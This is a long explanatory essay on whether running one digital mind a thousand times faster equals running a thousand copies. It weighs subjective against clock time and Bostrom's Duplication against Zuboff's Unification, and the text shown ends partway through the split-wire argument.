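# One Faster Mind or Many Copies: Two Ways to Multiply the Value of Digital Lives

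## What it means to speed up a mind or to copy it

A digital mind is a computer system that has experiences. It might feel pain or enjoy a joke, or its experiences might have little in common with a human's. People disagree about whether any such system exists yet. Philosophers and economists have written about the possibility partly because anyone with enough hardware can run a program faster or copy it exactly, and nobody can do either to a brain.

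Suppose a program is a mind. Someone could run it for one year at a thousand times the speed of a human brain, or run a thousand copies of it at ordinary human speed for the same year. Both plans seem to fit a thousand years of experience into one calendar year, which suggests that they are equally valuable. Whether they are is a question partly for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, and partly for the philosophy of mind, because the answer depends on what counts as more experience.

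### Digital minds and emulations

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, whether an AI system or a brain simulation. They surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will have created one by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital mind to be an AI system built by machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who already find digital minds plausible or important, so the 90% is better evidence that informed people take the idea seriously than that the idea is right.

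An emulation, a mind produced by software that reproduces the working of a particular brain, is the kind of digital mind that allows the cleanest comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describe the basic procedure as scanning one brain in detail and then building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish an emulation, which produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, from a simulation, which may produce them by any means.

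Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation more formally. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at step t, and let I be its input. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain's output is a function of its state. A program simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its own update rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Because t counts steps, the definition doesn't fix how many seconds a step takes, and Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly allow an emulation to match its original "possibly with a speed difference".

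*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

Nobody is close to emulating a human being. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's whole brain at once. Size is less of an obstacle than it was. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain, on 11.2 million processor cores. But they derived the model from MRI scans, which do not show individual synapses, so the software had to generate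 the connections, and the result is not a copy of any particular person's brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues leave aside whether an emulation would feel anything. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that a faithful enough emulation would, because the right computation can produce a mind in silicon as well as in carbon. Other philosophers, such as John Searle, have rejected views of this kind. If Searle is right, neither a fast emulation nor a thousand slow ones would have any experience to compare. What follows therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that emulations are conscious.

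### Speed, clock time and subjective time

Clock time is the time measured by an ordinary clock outside the mind. Subjective time is the amount of mental life a mind gets through, measured by how long the same processing would take at normal human speed. A mind's speed, s, is its subjective time divided by clock time, so a human being has s = 1. An emulation at s = 1,000 gets through a subjective year in under nine hours, and a ten-second voice message lasts nearly three hours from its point of view.

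One reason to start with emulations is that an emulation has a biological original, whose pace defines normal speed. It is much less clear what running an AI system of some unfamiliar design "at s = 1" would mean, because it has no such original.

Subjective time in this sense differs from how long something seems to take. A dull meeting seems long even though the people in it are not thinking more thoughts per minute than usual. Changing s changes the rate of all the processing, including whatever processing produces the sense that time is dragging. This definition leaves open whether subjective time is what matters for welfare, and some philosophers doubt that it is.

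Neuroscientists already track 1/s, the ratio of wall-clock time to simulated biological time, which *Metadata practices for simulation workflows* (2024) calls the "real time factor". Researchers who study slow processes such as learning want this factor well below 1, because at 1 a simulation takes as long as the process does in the brain.

Real systems run both slower and faster than normal speed. In November 2025 GeekWire, a technology news site, reported on a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, nearly 10 million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The machine needed up to 32 seconds to compute one second of brain activity, so s was about 1/32, and a year of computing at that rate would cover eleven or twelve days of mouse life. BrainScaleS-2, a system of chips from Heidelberg University, runs faster than normal speed. Its neurons are small analog circuits whose voltages follow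 the same dynamics as a nerve cell's, only much faster. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) put the default speed-up at s = 1,000 and note that users can change it within limits. A fully equipped unit is nowhere near a mind, with about twelve thousand neurons, or one for every seven million in a human brain.

### Identical copies and diverging copies

Copying an emulation means loading the same program, in the same state, onto another machine or another part of the same machine. At the moment of copying, every copy has the same memories and character and is about to say the same thing. What each copy does next depends on the inputs it receives.

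Identical copies receive the same inputs and go through exactly the same states for as long as they run. Diverging copies start from the same state but receive different inputs and come to lead different lives. Copies diverge by default. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that emulations may behave differently because of noise or chaos, and that even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny initial difference grows until the two histories have little in common. To keep copies identical, an operator would have to match every input and every random number.

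Most uses that people imagine for copies involve divergence. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* describes a digital person who makes hundreds of copies of themselves, each of which tries a different approach to a problem. It also describes experimenters who pay New Yorkers to make copies of themselves who move to Chicago, to find out how moving affects a person. Neither would be useful if the copies all had the same experiences.

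The distinction between identical and diverging copies matters because doubts about copying mainly concern identical ones. If two copies move to different cities and make different friends, hardly anyone would deny that there are two streams of experience. But some philosophers think there is only one stream if both copies go through exactly the same states.

### The standard comparison

Let N be the number of minds, s their speed, and T the number of calendar years for which they run. The total amount of mental life, in subjective life-years, is then

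N × s × T.

If the minds run at different speeds or for different periods, the total subjective time is the sum of each mind's speed multiplied by its running time. The standard comparison is between one mind running at a thousand times normal speed for a calendar year and a thousand copies running at normal speed for the same year, so it is enough to multiply the number of minds by their speed and running time. Both arrangements give the same total, as do others.

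| Arrangement | N | s | T | Subjective life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast mind | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| A thousand copies at normal speed | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ten copies at a hundred times normal speed | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One mind at normal speed for a millennium | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The totals match, but the lives are very different. If the scanned brain belonged to a woman of thirty, then at the end of the year the fast mind is 1,030 subjective years old, while each of the thousand copies is thirty-one. The fast mind can look back on a millennium, though she may not remember all of it.

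### Where the equality comes from

The idea that speed and numbers are two routes to the same kind of gain appears in Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Their subject is what they call a super-beneficiary, a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. The term is a politer name for the "utility monster" of the philosopher Robert Nozick, an imaginary creature that gains so much from every sacrifice others make for it that utilitarianism seems to require everyone to be sacrificed to it. Derek Parfit replied that a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine, but that a population millions of times larger is not. Shulman and Bostrom's point is that population size is only one such quantity. They list nine paths by which digital minds could get far more welfare out of each unit of resources than people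 do:

- reproductive capacity
- cost of living
- subjective speed
- hedonic skew (more of life spent in pleasant states)
- hedonic range (pleasures beyond the human scale)
- inexpensive preferences
- preference strength
- objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and flourishing
- mind scale

Copying comes under the first of these and speeding up under the third. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people can copy software as fast as they can supply hardware for it, so population growth that would take humans centuries could fit into a fraction of one lifetime. They also note that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do. They add that if such a mind lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, the well-being it gains from living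 longer is measured by the subjective years.

The list does mix individual advantages with collective ones. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that a super-beneficiary is by definition an individual, while being able to reproduce only lets digital minds outweigh humans collectively. A thousand copies at normal speed need not include one that is better than a human at turning resources into well-being. The objection to the word is fair, but Shulman and Bostrom's abstract does distinguish the collective benefits of mass-produced minds from the claims of extraordinary individuals. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected the number of digital minds to matter more than extraordinary individuals, at least early on. Asked to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system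 created by 2040, they gave median estimates implying that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Most doubted that individuals with over a thousand times the human capacity would contribute much to total welfare in the first ten years.

Treating a thousandfold gain along one path as equal to a thousandfold gain along another requires two further claims, which Bostrom and Shulman make in a later paper. The first is that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one run, other things being equal. The second is that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so that running the same computation in half the time gives the same quantity and quality of experience. They offer both claims "very tentatively", as propositions that seem to have some plausibility, and give no argument for either.

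Most of the equality follows from these two propositions. In one year, the fast mind completes a computation that would take a thousand years at normal speed. The proposition about speed implies that its experience is the same as it would have been over those thousand years, so the first row of the table contains as much experience as the last. The proposition about runs implies that a thousand copies running for a year have a thousand times as much experience as one copy has in that year.

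Neither proposition, however, compares one experience a thousand years long with a thousand experiences of a year each. Comparing them requires the further assumption that experience adds up along a life in the same way as it adds up across machines. Bostrom and Shulman list the number of copies, the number of repetitions and the duration (clock time multiplied by speed) as separate respects in which there can be more experience, but they do not say how much of one equals a given amount of another. Their proposition about runs, in its precise form, also concerns independent runs of the same computation, which means identical copies, the more doubtful kind. The argument for diverging copies rests more naturally on the simpler idea that there are more conscious subjects.

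### What the equality takes for granted

Equal amounts of experience are not enough to show that the two options are equally good. If w is the average value of a subjective year, the value of an arrangement is w × N × s × T, and the options are equally good only if w stays the same whichever of the other numbers grows. That requires several assumptions, and seven cases from philosophy, futurist economics and computing test them.

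Treating a faster mind and many copies as equal in value assumes that speed multiplies welfare, so that a mind at double speed gets twice as much good or harm out of an hour on the clock. The test case is a single recorded life replayed at different speeds. The equality also assumes that copying multiplies experience. The hard case is two brains in exactly the same state, which may have two experiences or only one. Even if every extra run adds experience, it might add no value when the same life has already run, so the equality also requires repeated lives to keep their worth.

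The formula gives the same total whether a year extends an existing life or belongs to someone new. This distinction arises in three cases: a person could live longer or live in several copies, a thousand years could go to one life or be divided among a thousand lives, and spare hardware could speed up an existing mind or run new ones.

The remaining assumption, an engineering one, is that a thousandfold speed-up costs the same as a thousand copies. If it doesn't, the same money buys more life-years one way than the other. We can test this by comparing how much speed-up and how many copies a fixed stock of computers can support.

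## One recorded life replayed at different speeds

The number s belongs in the formula N × s × T only if a subjective year is worth the same however little clock time it takes. Shulman and Bostrom think it is, and cite *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in support. In that paper, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which says that whenever the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. One of their examples is a prison sentence. If a court gives a fast emulation four years, that could mean four calendar years, which might be thousands of years for the prisoner, or four subjective years, which might be over in a couple of days. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky "formulate (but do not argue for)" the principle, so the citation provides no argument for Shulman and Bostrom's view.

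The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks the principle is much harder to defend than it looks. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), he imagines a woman called Simone whose nervous system contains tiny probes from birth. The probes record all her neural activity, down to the level of molecules, and after she dies people use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times, at different speeds. Some runs take decades and others take less than an hour. If consciousness doesn't depend on what a brain is made of, each run produces a new person who has all of Simone's experiences in the same order.

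Many people conclude that these lives all contain the same welfare, at least as far as welfare depends on how a life feels. Suppose Simone lived for L years and her experiences were worth W in total. A replay at speed s takes L/s calendar years. If it is still worth W, it produces s × W/L of welfare per calendar year, which is s times the original rate. An eighty-year life replayed in an hour runs at about 700,000 times normal speed, so on this reasoning that hour contains about 700,000 times as much good and bad as an average hour of the original.

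The idea is older than Simone. In an online discussion, *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) wrote that if a happiness algorithm takes 20 steps, running those steps matters equally however quickly a computer runs them. Mogensen grants that if runs at different speeds were equally good, the best explanation might well be that subjective duration is what counts. But he denies that we have good reason to think they are equally good, and he tries to rebut two arguments that they are.

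### Could Simone tell the runs apart?

One argument is that no version of Simone could tell which run she was in. Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) states the principle behind this argument: if two experiences feel exactly the same, they have equal intrinsic value.

Mogensen finds it hard to say what "exactly the same" means for experiences that take time. Seeming the same afterwards isn't enough. Someone who had one minute of pain and false memories of five more may end up in the same state as someone who really had six, but six minutes of pain is much worse. So the experiences have to match at every moment, and we then need to know which moments to compare.

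We could compare the runs by clock time, setting the tenth minute of one beside the tenth minute of the other. By then Simone is thirteen years old in the one-hour run but a newborn in a run that takes decades, so her experiences clearly differ. Or we could compare her thirteenth birthday in each run, in which case everything matches. But each comparison presupposes that the kind of time it uses, clock or subjective, is the kind that counts.

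One way out might be to call two experiences indistinguishable if there is *some* way of pairing their moments so that the subject could never tell paired moments apart. This doesn't favour either kind of time in advance. Mogensen's counterexample is a very simple mind that feels a pain of constant intensity for one second and has no memory beyond the few milliseconds it needs to experience anything as present. Suppose the same mind instead feels that pain for two seconds. The function f(t) = 2t pairs every moment of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one (0.3 seconds with 0.6 seconds, for example) and leaves no moment unpaired. The mind couldn't tell any of the paired moments apart, so the two pains are indistinguishable by this definition, even though two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

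The example refutes the claim that experiences indistinguishable in this sense have equal value, but it doesn't show that clock time is the right measure. Someone who favors subjective time can agree that the two-second pain is worse. If the mind runs at the same speed both times, the longer pain involves twice as much processing, so it also lasts twice as long in subjective time. The two measures give different results only if the two-second pain is the one-second pain in slow motion, and then it is much less obvious which is worse.

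We could repair the argument by requiring a pairing that matches each step of the underlying process in one run with the same step in the other. Simone's runs meet this requirement. The one-second and two-second pains don't if the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, because the longer one has twice as many steps. But the argument would then depend on the claim that the same processing produces the same welfare, rather than on what Simone could notice.

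Arguments for clock time can also beg the question. Vacchablogga considers the argument that a ten-minute pain is more pain than a five-minute one, since we could describe it as ten one-minute pains instead of five. The post answers that more pain is worse only if other things are equal. Here the subjective rates differ, and the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

### The same computation, or the same brain

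The other argument Mogensen considers starts from the processing. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves from one configuration to the next according to fixed rules. The model specifies the order of the configurations but not how long the machine spends in each. If a mind is a computation of this kind, and every run of Simone's life is the same computation, it seems that how long a run takes can't matter to how good the life is.

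Mogensen replies that the absence of timing from the model is a limitation of the model and doesn't show that timing is irrelevant to minds. Critics of the computational theory of mind have long complained that real thinking unfolds in real time, and defenders usually answer by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes for each operation. Someone can also think that computers could be conscious without thinking that timing is irrelevant. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) list dependence on physical time among fourteen examples in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of challenges to digital consciousness. They observe that constraints on timing would violate the letter of the view that computational organisation determines consciousness, though arguably not its spirit.

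That refutes the argument from Turing machines, but the intuition behind it doesn't depend on computers. Suppose two physically identical brains go through exactly the same events, one twice as fast as the other. In the faster brain, signals travel twice as fast and the gaps between neural firings are half as long, so an hour of activity in the slower brain takes thirty minutes in the faster one. It is natural to say that the two have had equally good or bad experiences, whichever theory of consciousness is true.

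Mogensen's objection applies here too, in a milder form. We can call the two histories the same only if we leave out how long each event takes, which people who favour clock time consider relevant. But they can no longer object that the model is too crude. If the slower brain's headache is twice as bad, the difference must come from duration alone, because the slower brain has no extra thoughts or nerve impulses.

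Relativity doesn't support either side. Contributors to Tomasik's discussion worried that objective time depends on the observer's frame of reference, so the badness of a pain would depend on who measured it. Mogensen avoids this problem by using the sufferer's proper time, which is the time on an ideal clock that travels with her. All observers agree on how much proper time has passed.

Kalish, in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to explain what is odd about giving the slower brain more welfare. If we slow a brain down, the same neurons fire the same number of times and the brain gets through the same number of hormone molecules. We could get a bigger number by counting the molecules in use at each instant and adding up the counts, but nobody would take the result for the amount of hormone. Measuring pain by the clock involves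 a sum of just this kind,

∫ E(t) dt,

where E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time t. Kalish proposes instead

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt,

where T(t) is how far the mind's stream of thought has got by clock time t, and T′(t) is the rate at which it is advancing. For a mind that runs at a constant speed, T′ is just s, so Kalish's formula gives the multiplier that Shulman and Bostrom need.

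Whether to accept it depends on what sort of quantity pain is. If the amount of pain in an experience is fixed, like the number of pages in a book, slowing the experience down adds nothing. But if pain adds up over time, like the electricity a lamp uses, slowing the experience down makes it worse. Kalish lists static mental states, such as Mogensen's constant pain, as a possible counterexample to the formula, and they do look more like the lamp.

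Other parts of a good life are clearly like the book. If Simone writes four novels in one run, she writes four in every run, and Kalish points out that compressing a life doesn't change the number of its achievements. A faster run therefore fits more achievement into a calendar year, whichever view of pain is right. Mogensen's argument mainly concerns experiences that feel good or bad, and he doesn't assume that welfare consists only of these. Some goods, however, don't multiply on either measure. A woman who wants her sister to recover from an illness doesn't get twice as much of what she wants by thinking twice as fast.

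### Racing thoughts and frames of experience

Defenders of subjective time could also try to explain what it is, and hope that this makes its importance obvious. Mogensen considers two theories of felt duration, the experience of time as passing quickly or slowly, which he distinguishes from beliefs about how long something took. He finds both theories plausible, but thinks neither makes felt duration matter in itself.

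On one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen accepts that racing thoughts may explain the student's experience, but he sees no reason why they would make a pain in your leg, for example, any worse, unless they also happened to make it more intense.

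Kalish objects that racing thoughts are the wrong thing to imagine. If someone sped up your thoughts one by one, at some point you would stop feeling that your mind was racing and start to see the world in slow motion. Kalish suggests that the thoughts that cause this change are part of you, not just things that happen to you, so when they speed up there is more of a subject to feel the pain. Kalish reports Mogensen's reply that it isn't obvious why we should identify with our thoughts more than with our feelings.

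A simpler reason to doubt that the car crash tells us much about Simone is that thought speeds up in a crash while the world doesn't, whereas in a fast replay the pain, the thoughts and the recorded surroundings all speed up together. Nothing seems slow to her. Mogensen himself notes that a fast emulation would probably not feel time dragging, and he proposes asking whether the quantities that change in a crash have different normal values in different minds. But in a fast emulation, thought has its normal speed relative to pain. The speed of the whole mind, pain included, may still matter even if the speed of thought relative to pain doesn't.

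The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Some evidence for frames in human vision is that people who watch a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. Perhaps, then, a mind with a higher frame rate has more pain per minute. Mogensen replies that a mind with continuous experience seems possible. It would have no frames, but its pains would still be worse the longer they lasted. So frames can't be the basic unit of pain, and we need another reason to think that having more of them is worse.

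A higher frame rate might let a mind feel brief spikes of pain that a lower one would blur. Some philosophers think that badness rises faster than intensity, which would make the pain with spikes worse than the blurred one. For example, if badness were the square of intensity, a pain that alternated evenly between intensities of 2 and 8 would have an average badness of 34, while the same pain blurred into a steady 5 would have a badness of 25. This gives no reason to think that a higher frame rate makes a steady pain worse.

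Mogensen's more general suggestion is that we may be conscious only in flashes, or percepts, with gaps between them too short to notice, and that a higher frame rate packs the percepts more tightly. If each percept lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, pain fills x/(x + y) of the time. The most that a higher frame rate can do is close the gaps, which makes the pain worse by a factor of at most

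(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

If percepts last 10 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 40, the factor can be at most 5, whether the mind runs at ten times or a million times normal speed. For the factor to reach 1,000, the gaps would have to be 999 times as long as the percepts, and we would be unconscious for 99.9% of our waking lives.

Even the factor of 5 assumes that percepts stay 10 milliseconds long as they become more frequent. In a replay of Simone's life they would presumably shrink, since the computer speeds everything up by the same amount. At s = 1,000 a percept would last 10 microseconds and a gap 40, so pain would still fill a fifth of the time and the speed-up would add nothing. As Mogensen says, this kind of explanation also makes clock time the measure, because the pain gets worse only by filling more clock time. The cap would not apply if percepts had no duration, a possibility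 that Kalish mentions, crediting Michael St. Jules, but thinks unlikely. We would then have to count percepts instead of adding up their lengths, and doubling the frame rate would double the pain.

Mogensen presents his paper as a challenge, not as proof that subjective duration is irrelevant, and admits that somebody may yet find a better theory. In a 2023 working-paper version, he also gave some credence to the idea that longer pains are worse for reasons that have nothing essentially to do with time, however we measure it.

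His arguments conflict with an intuition that is very hard to give up. Kalish imagines finishing the essay and waking up in an arcade, where somebody lifts off your headset and you remember that your whole life so far was a game that took a few minutes. Measured by the clock, all your joys and griefs count for only a few minutes. Kalish concedes that you would feel the same on waking if the game had merely implanted the memories, so the player's reaction is weak evidence. A better example from Kalish is a choice between one second of agony and half a second of the same agony, compressed so that it contains a million subjective years. By clock time the half-second is better, but hardly anyone would choose it, and memory has nothing to do with the choice. On balance, subjective time still seems the more plausible measure for whole minds, but the case for it rests on judgements about examples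 like this one, and nobody has convincingly explained why those judgements are right.

### Clock time and slow minds

If clock time is nevertheless the right measure, s drops out of the formula and an arrangement's welfare depends on N × T. In the standard comparison, one mind running at a thousand times normal speed for a calendar year gets one year's worth of welfare, while a thousand copies at normal speed get a thousand years' worth, provided that separate runs add experience.

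Nor is there any reason to stop at normal speed. Suppose that a stock of computers fixes N × s at 1,000, so that halving the speed of every mind makes room for twice as many. Over one calendar year the possibilities include these:

| Minds | Speed | Subjective time for each mind | Total subjective years | Total years by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
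| 100,000 | 1/100 | under 4 days | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | under 9 hours | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If C is the fixed value of N × s, the total by the clock is C × T/s, which grows without limit as s falls. Mogensen does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the clock-time measure. In practice, every extra mind needs memory, which limits how many can run, and below some speed a mind might be too slow to be conscious. Within those limits, the best use of the computers by this measure would be to run a vast number of happy minds very slowly, each taking a year to live through one working day.

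Most people will find this hard to believe. Minds whose virtual surroundings slow down with them could not notice the benefit. Even more strangely, a surgeon who had to operate on an emulation without anaesthetic could make an hour of agony a thousand times less bad by running the emulation through it in 3.6 seconds, though the patient would remember every minute.

Still, these cases add less to the argument than they seem to, because anyone who accepts the clock-time measure already accepts that a slow run of Simone's life contains more welfare than a fast one. Slowing everybody down applies the same judgement on a larger scale. Measuring welfare by subjective time also has alarming consequences. At a million times normal speed, a mind in pain would suffer for more than eleven days every second, and for about nine centuries if the machine were left on overnight.

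A more serious objection is that it isn't clear when an experience fills an hour of clock time. An operator could run a thousand minds at normal speed on a thousand ordinary machines, or run them in turns on one machine that is a thousand times as fast, freezing each mind while the others run. The minds couldn't tell the difference, but on the shared machine each is active for less than nine hours a year. If a frozen mind feels nothing, the thousand minds together have one year of experience by the clock, no more than a single fast mind. If a frozen mind goes on feeling whatever it felt when it stopped, the total is a thousand years again, but then pausing a mind for a thousand years while it has a headache would make the headache last a thousand years.

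Mogensen's discussion of frames allows that consciousness might hold each content until the next one arrives, as a screen does, or might flicker on and off. So a supporter of clock time must either let welfare depend on how a computer schedules its work or treat a long pause as a long experience. Someone could accept one of these consequences, but they count against clock time in a way that the slow minds alone do not. Subjective time avoids the problem because the amount of processing is the same in every case.

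Anyone unsure which measure is right has some reason to prefer copies to speed. If we set the two measures to agree at normal human speed, a thousand copies have 1,000 years' worth of welfare on either measure, while the fast mind has 1,000 on one and 1 on the other, for an expected total of 500.5 at even odds. The same reasoning favours slow minds over normal ones, but the size of their advantage depends on the speed at which we set the measures to agree, which is an arbitrary choice. If they agree at normal speed, even a 1% chance that clock time is right gives the million slow minds an expected total of 10,990, about eleven times that of the thousand normal copies. If they agree at a thousandth of normal speed, the same 1% chance gives the slow minds 1,000 and the normal copies about 990, a difference of about 1%.

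## Two brains in exactly the same state

If a thousand copies each run for a year, they have a thousand years of experience in total only if every run adds experience of its own. Bostrom (2006) asks in *Quantity of experience* whether each run does so when the copies are identical.

Bostrom imagines two brains that match atom for atom and are in the same conscious state. Either brain alone would produce a certain experience. On the view he calls Duplication, the two brains produce two experiences that feel exactly alike, while on the view he calls Unification, both brains produce a single experience.

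Duplication and Unification are views about how many experiences there are, not how many people. Someone who accepts Duplication could say that one person has both experiences at once, and someone who accepts Unification could say that two people share a single experience. To add up happiness and suffering, we need to know how many experiences there are, but not whose they are.

Bostrom argues that the dispute over Duplication is about more than words, even though everyone agrees about the physical facts. He says part of Duplication's meaning lies in its implications for ethics and the theory of evidence, which people can seriously disagree about. Most of his arguments for Duplication therefore start from what would follow if it were false.

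### Copying a brain in pain

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If the copy will have a pain of its own, there is a strong reason not to make it. According to Unification, the copy adds no pain, so a person who cared only about pleasure and pain would have no objection. Unification also implies that putting a healthy brain into a state of agony would add no agony to the world if another brain, however far away, were already in exactly that state. Bostrom finds this very implausible, and most people will agree.

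Bostrom strengthens the argument by supposing that the universe is infinite, as he thinks the cosmological evidence suggests. Random physical processes have some tiny chance of producing a human brain in any given state, so in an infinite universe every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were true, each possible human experience would exist exactly once, and nobody could cause or prevent one. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can affect what experiences there are, so he rejects Unification.

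Marchal (2008), in *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a post to an online discussion group, calls this "wishful thinking". As a general rule Marchal is right, because a view can make ethics pointless and still be true. Bostrom has to reply that what we mean by asking how many experiences there are depends partly on ethics, so ethical judgements count as evidence about the answer. That won't convince anyone who thinks the number of experiences is a fact that doesn't depend on what we care about.

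But Marchal grants that Bostrom's case for Duplication is valid if we accept the usual physicalist picture of minds and brains, and he isn't defending Unification. He thinks ethics survives because some histories are common and others rare among all the computations that produce experience. How often an experience occurs therefore matters, which is close to what Duplication implies.

An infinite universe is also a problem for Duplication. If there are already infinitely many pains of every kind, one more doesn't increase the total. But Duplication at least lets us say that somebody's action caused this particular pain, which is enough for Bostrom's argument.

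Bostrom's argument about evidence avoids Marchal's complaint. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will measure 3.1 degrees instead because their instruments fail or they hallucinate. We can still trust our reading, because if the true temperature is 2.7 degrees, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. If Unification is true, however, there is only one experience of each precise kind, and presumably there are as many precise ways of seeing "3.1" as of seeing "2.7". The two readings would then be equally common among experiences whatever the true temperature was, so we could not use ours to infer it. Someone who accepts Unification could try to count brains instead of experiences when weighing evidence, but Bostrom expects any such repair to be less natural than accepting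 Duplication.

Unification also makes your experience depend on events that have no effect on you. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a series of states that some brain in another galaxy went through millions of years ago.

### One novel, two books

The only explicit opinion Bostrom could find in the literature favoured Unification, and it came from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines that a mad scientist has put your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. Electrodes feed both brains the same signals, so each has the experience of reading this page. The scientist instantly swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate. You surely haven't moved to the other end of the table, so it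 seems you are still where you were. The scientist then swaps the other three quarters one by one, and each time it seems you stay put.

All the matter on the left has now traded places with the matter on the right. If the scientist had simply picked up the two brains and swapped them, we would have said that you moved. Yet the two results differ only in their history. Zuboff doubts that history alone could determine which end of the table you are at, and concludes that there was only ever one subject, having one experience that occurred in both brains.

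Bostrom replies that this story is no problem for Duplication, because at every moment there are two lumps of brain matter and two experiences, one for each lump. We may not know whether to say that the brains changed places or stayed put and exchanged their matter, but there are two experiences either way. Zuboff himself says that the ordinary view treats the two experiences like a pair of matching ashtrays on a coffee table. If we sawed the ashtrays into quarters and exchanged the pieces one at a time, we might lose track of which ashtray was which, but there would still be two. He answers that a brain, like an ashtray, can be half in one place and half in another, but a subject or an experience can't.

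Zuboff proposes that an experience resembles a novel. A shop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has two books but only one novel and one Huck. In talks, Zuboff has cut two copies down the spine and swapped the halves, which left the novel unchanged. On this view, if a meteorite killed you halfway through reading a sentence, but a brain just like yours somewhere in the universe went on reading, you would go on reading too.

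The comparison makes Unification easier to understand but does not show that Unification is true. If a play opens in two theatres on the same night, there is one play and there are two performances. We still need a reason to think that a headache is more like the play than like a performance.

Zuboff later added a statistical argument. Suppose you find a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads. They came from either a box of fair coins or a box of double-headed ones, and this result is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely if they were double-headed. Zuboff thinks your existence is like the thousand heads. If being you required particular atoms to come together in a particular pattern, you were almost certain never to exist. If any atoms in any pattern that supports consciousness would do, your existence was no surprise. Zuboff infers that all conscious beings are the same person, a view called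 universalism, which he was still defending in 2024, according to Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*. But this argument concerns who you are, so even if you would have existed in either of two brains, it doesn't follow that two brains in pain contain only one pain.

### A wire split lengthwise

Another argument reaches the practical conclusion of Unification without comparing experiences to novels. Perhaps an experience has no definite number of physical copies, in which case the number can't matter. The process of turning one computer into two shows why the number might be indefinite.

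Bostrom describes a computer built from copper wires that runs a conscious mind together with its virtual surroundings. He then splits the computer lengthwise, starting with a single wire:

1. Signals travel along the wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a flat surface running along the middle of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation in where the imaginary surface was.
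4. We pull the two halves of the wire apart.

If we do the same to every wire, memory cell and logic gate, and adjust the power supply so that each half gets the current and voltage of the original, we end up with two computers running the same program. Duplication implies that there was one stream of experience at the start and two at the end, so the second must have appeared at some step. Imagining a surface can't have produced it, and pulling the halves apart only moves two things that were already working separately, so Bostrom concludes that the insulation produced it.

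The insulation changed how the machine would have behaved in other circumstances, while its actual behavior stayed the same. Without the insulation, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. With it, each half of the machine would respond to its own inputs regardless of what the other half was doing. Bostrom suggests that something like this independence makes two minds distinct.

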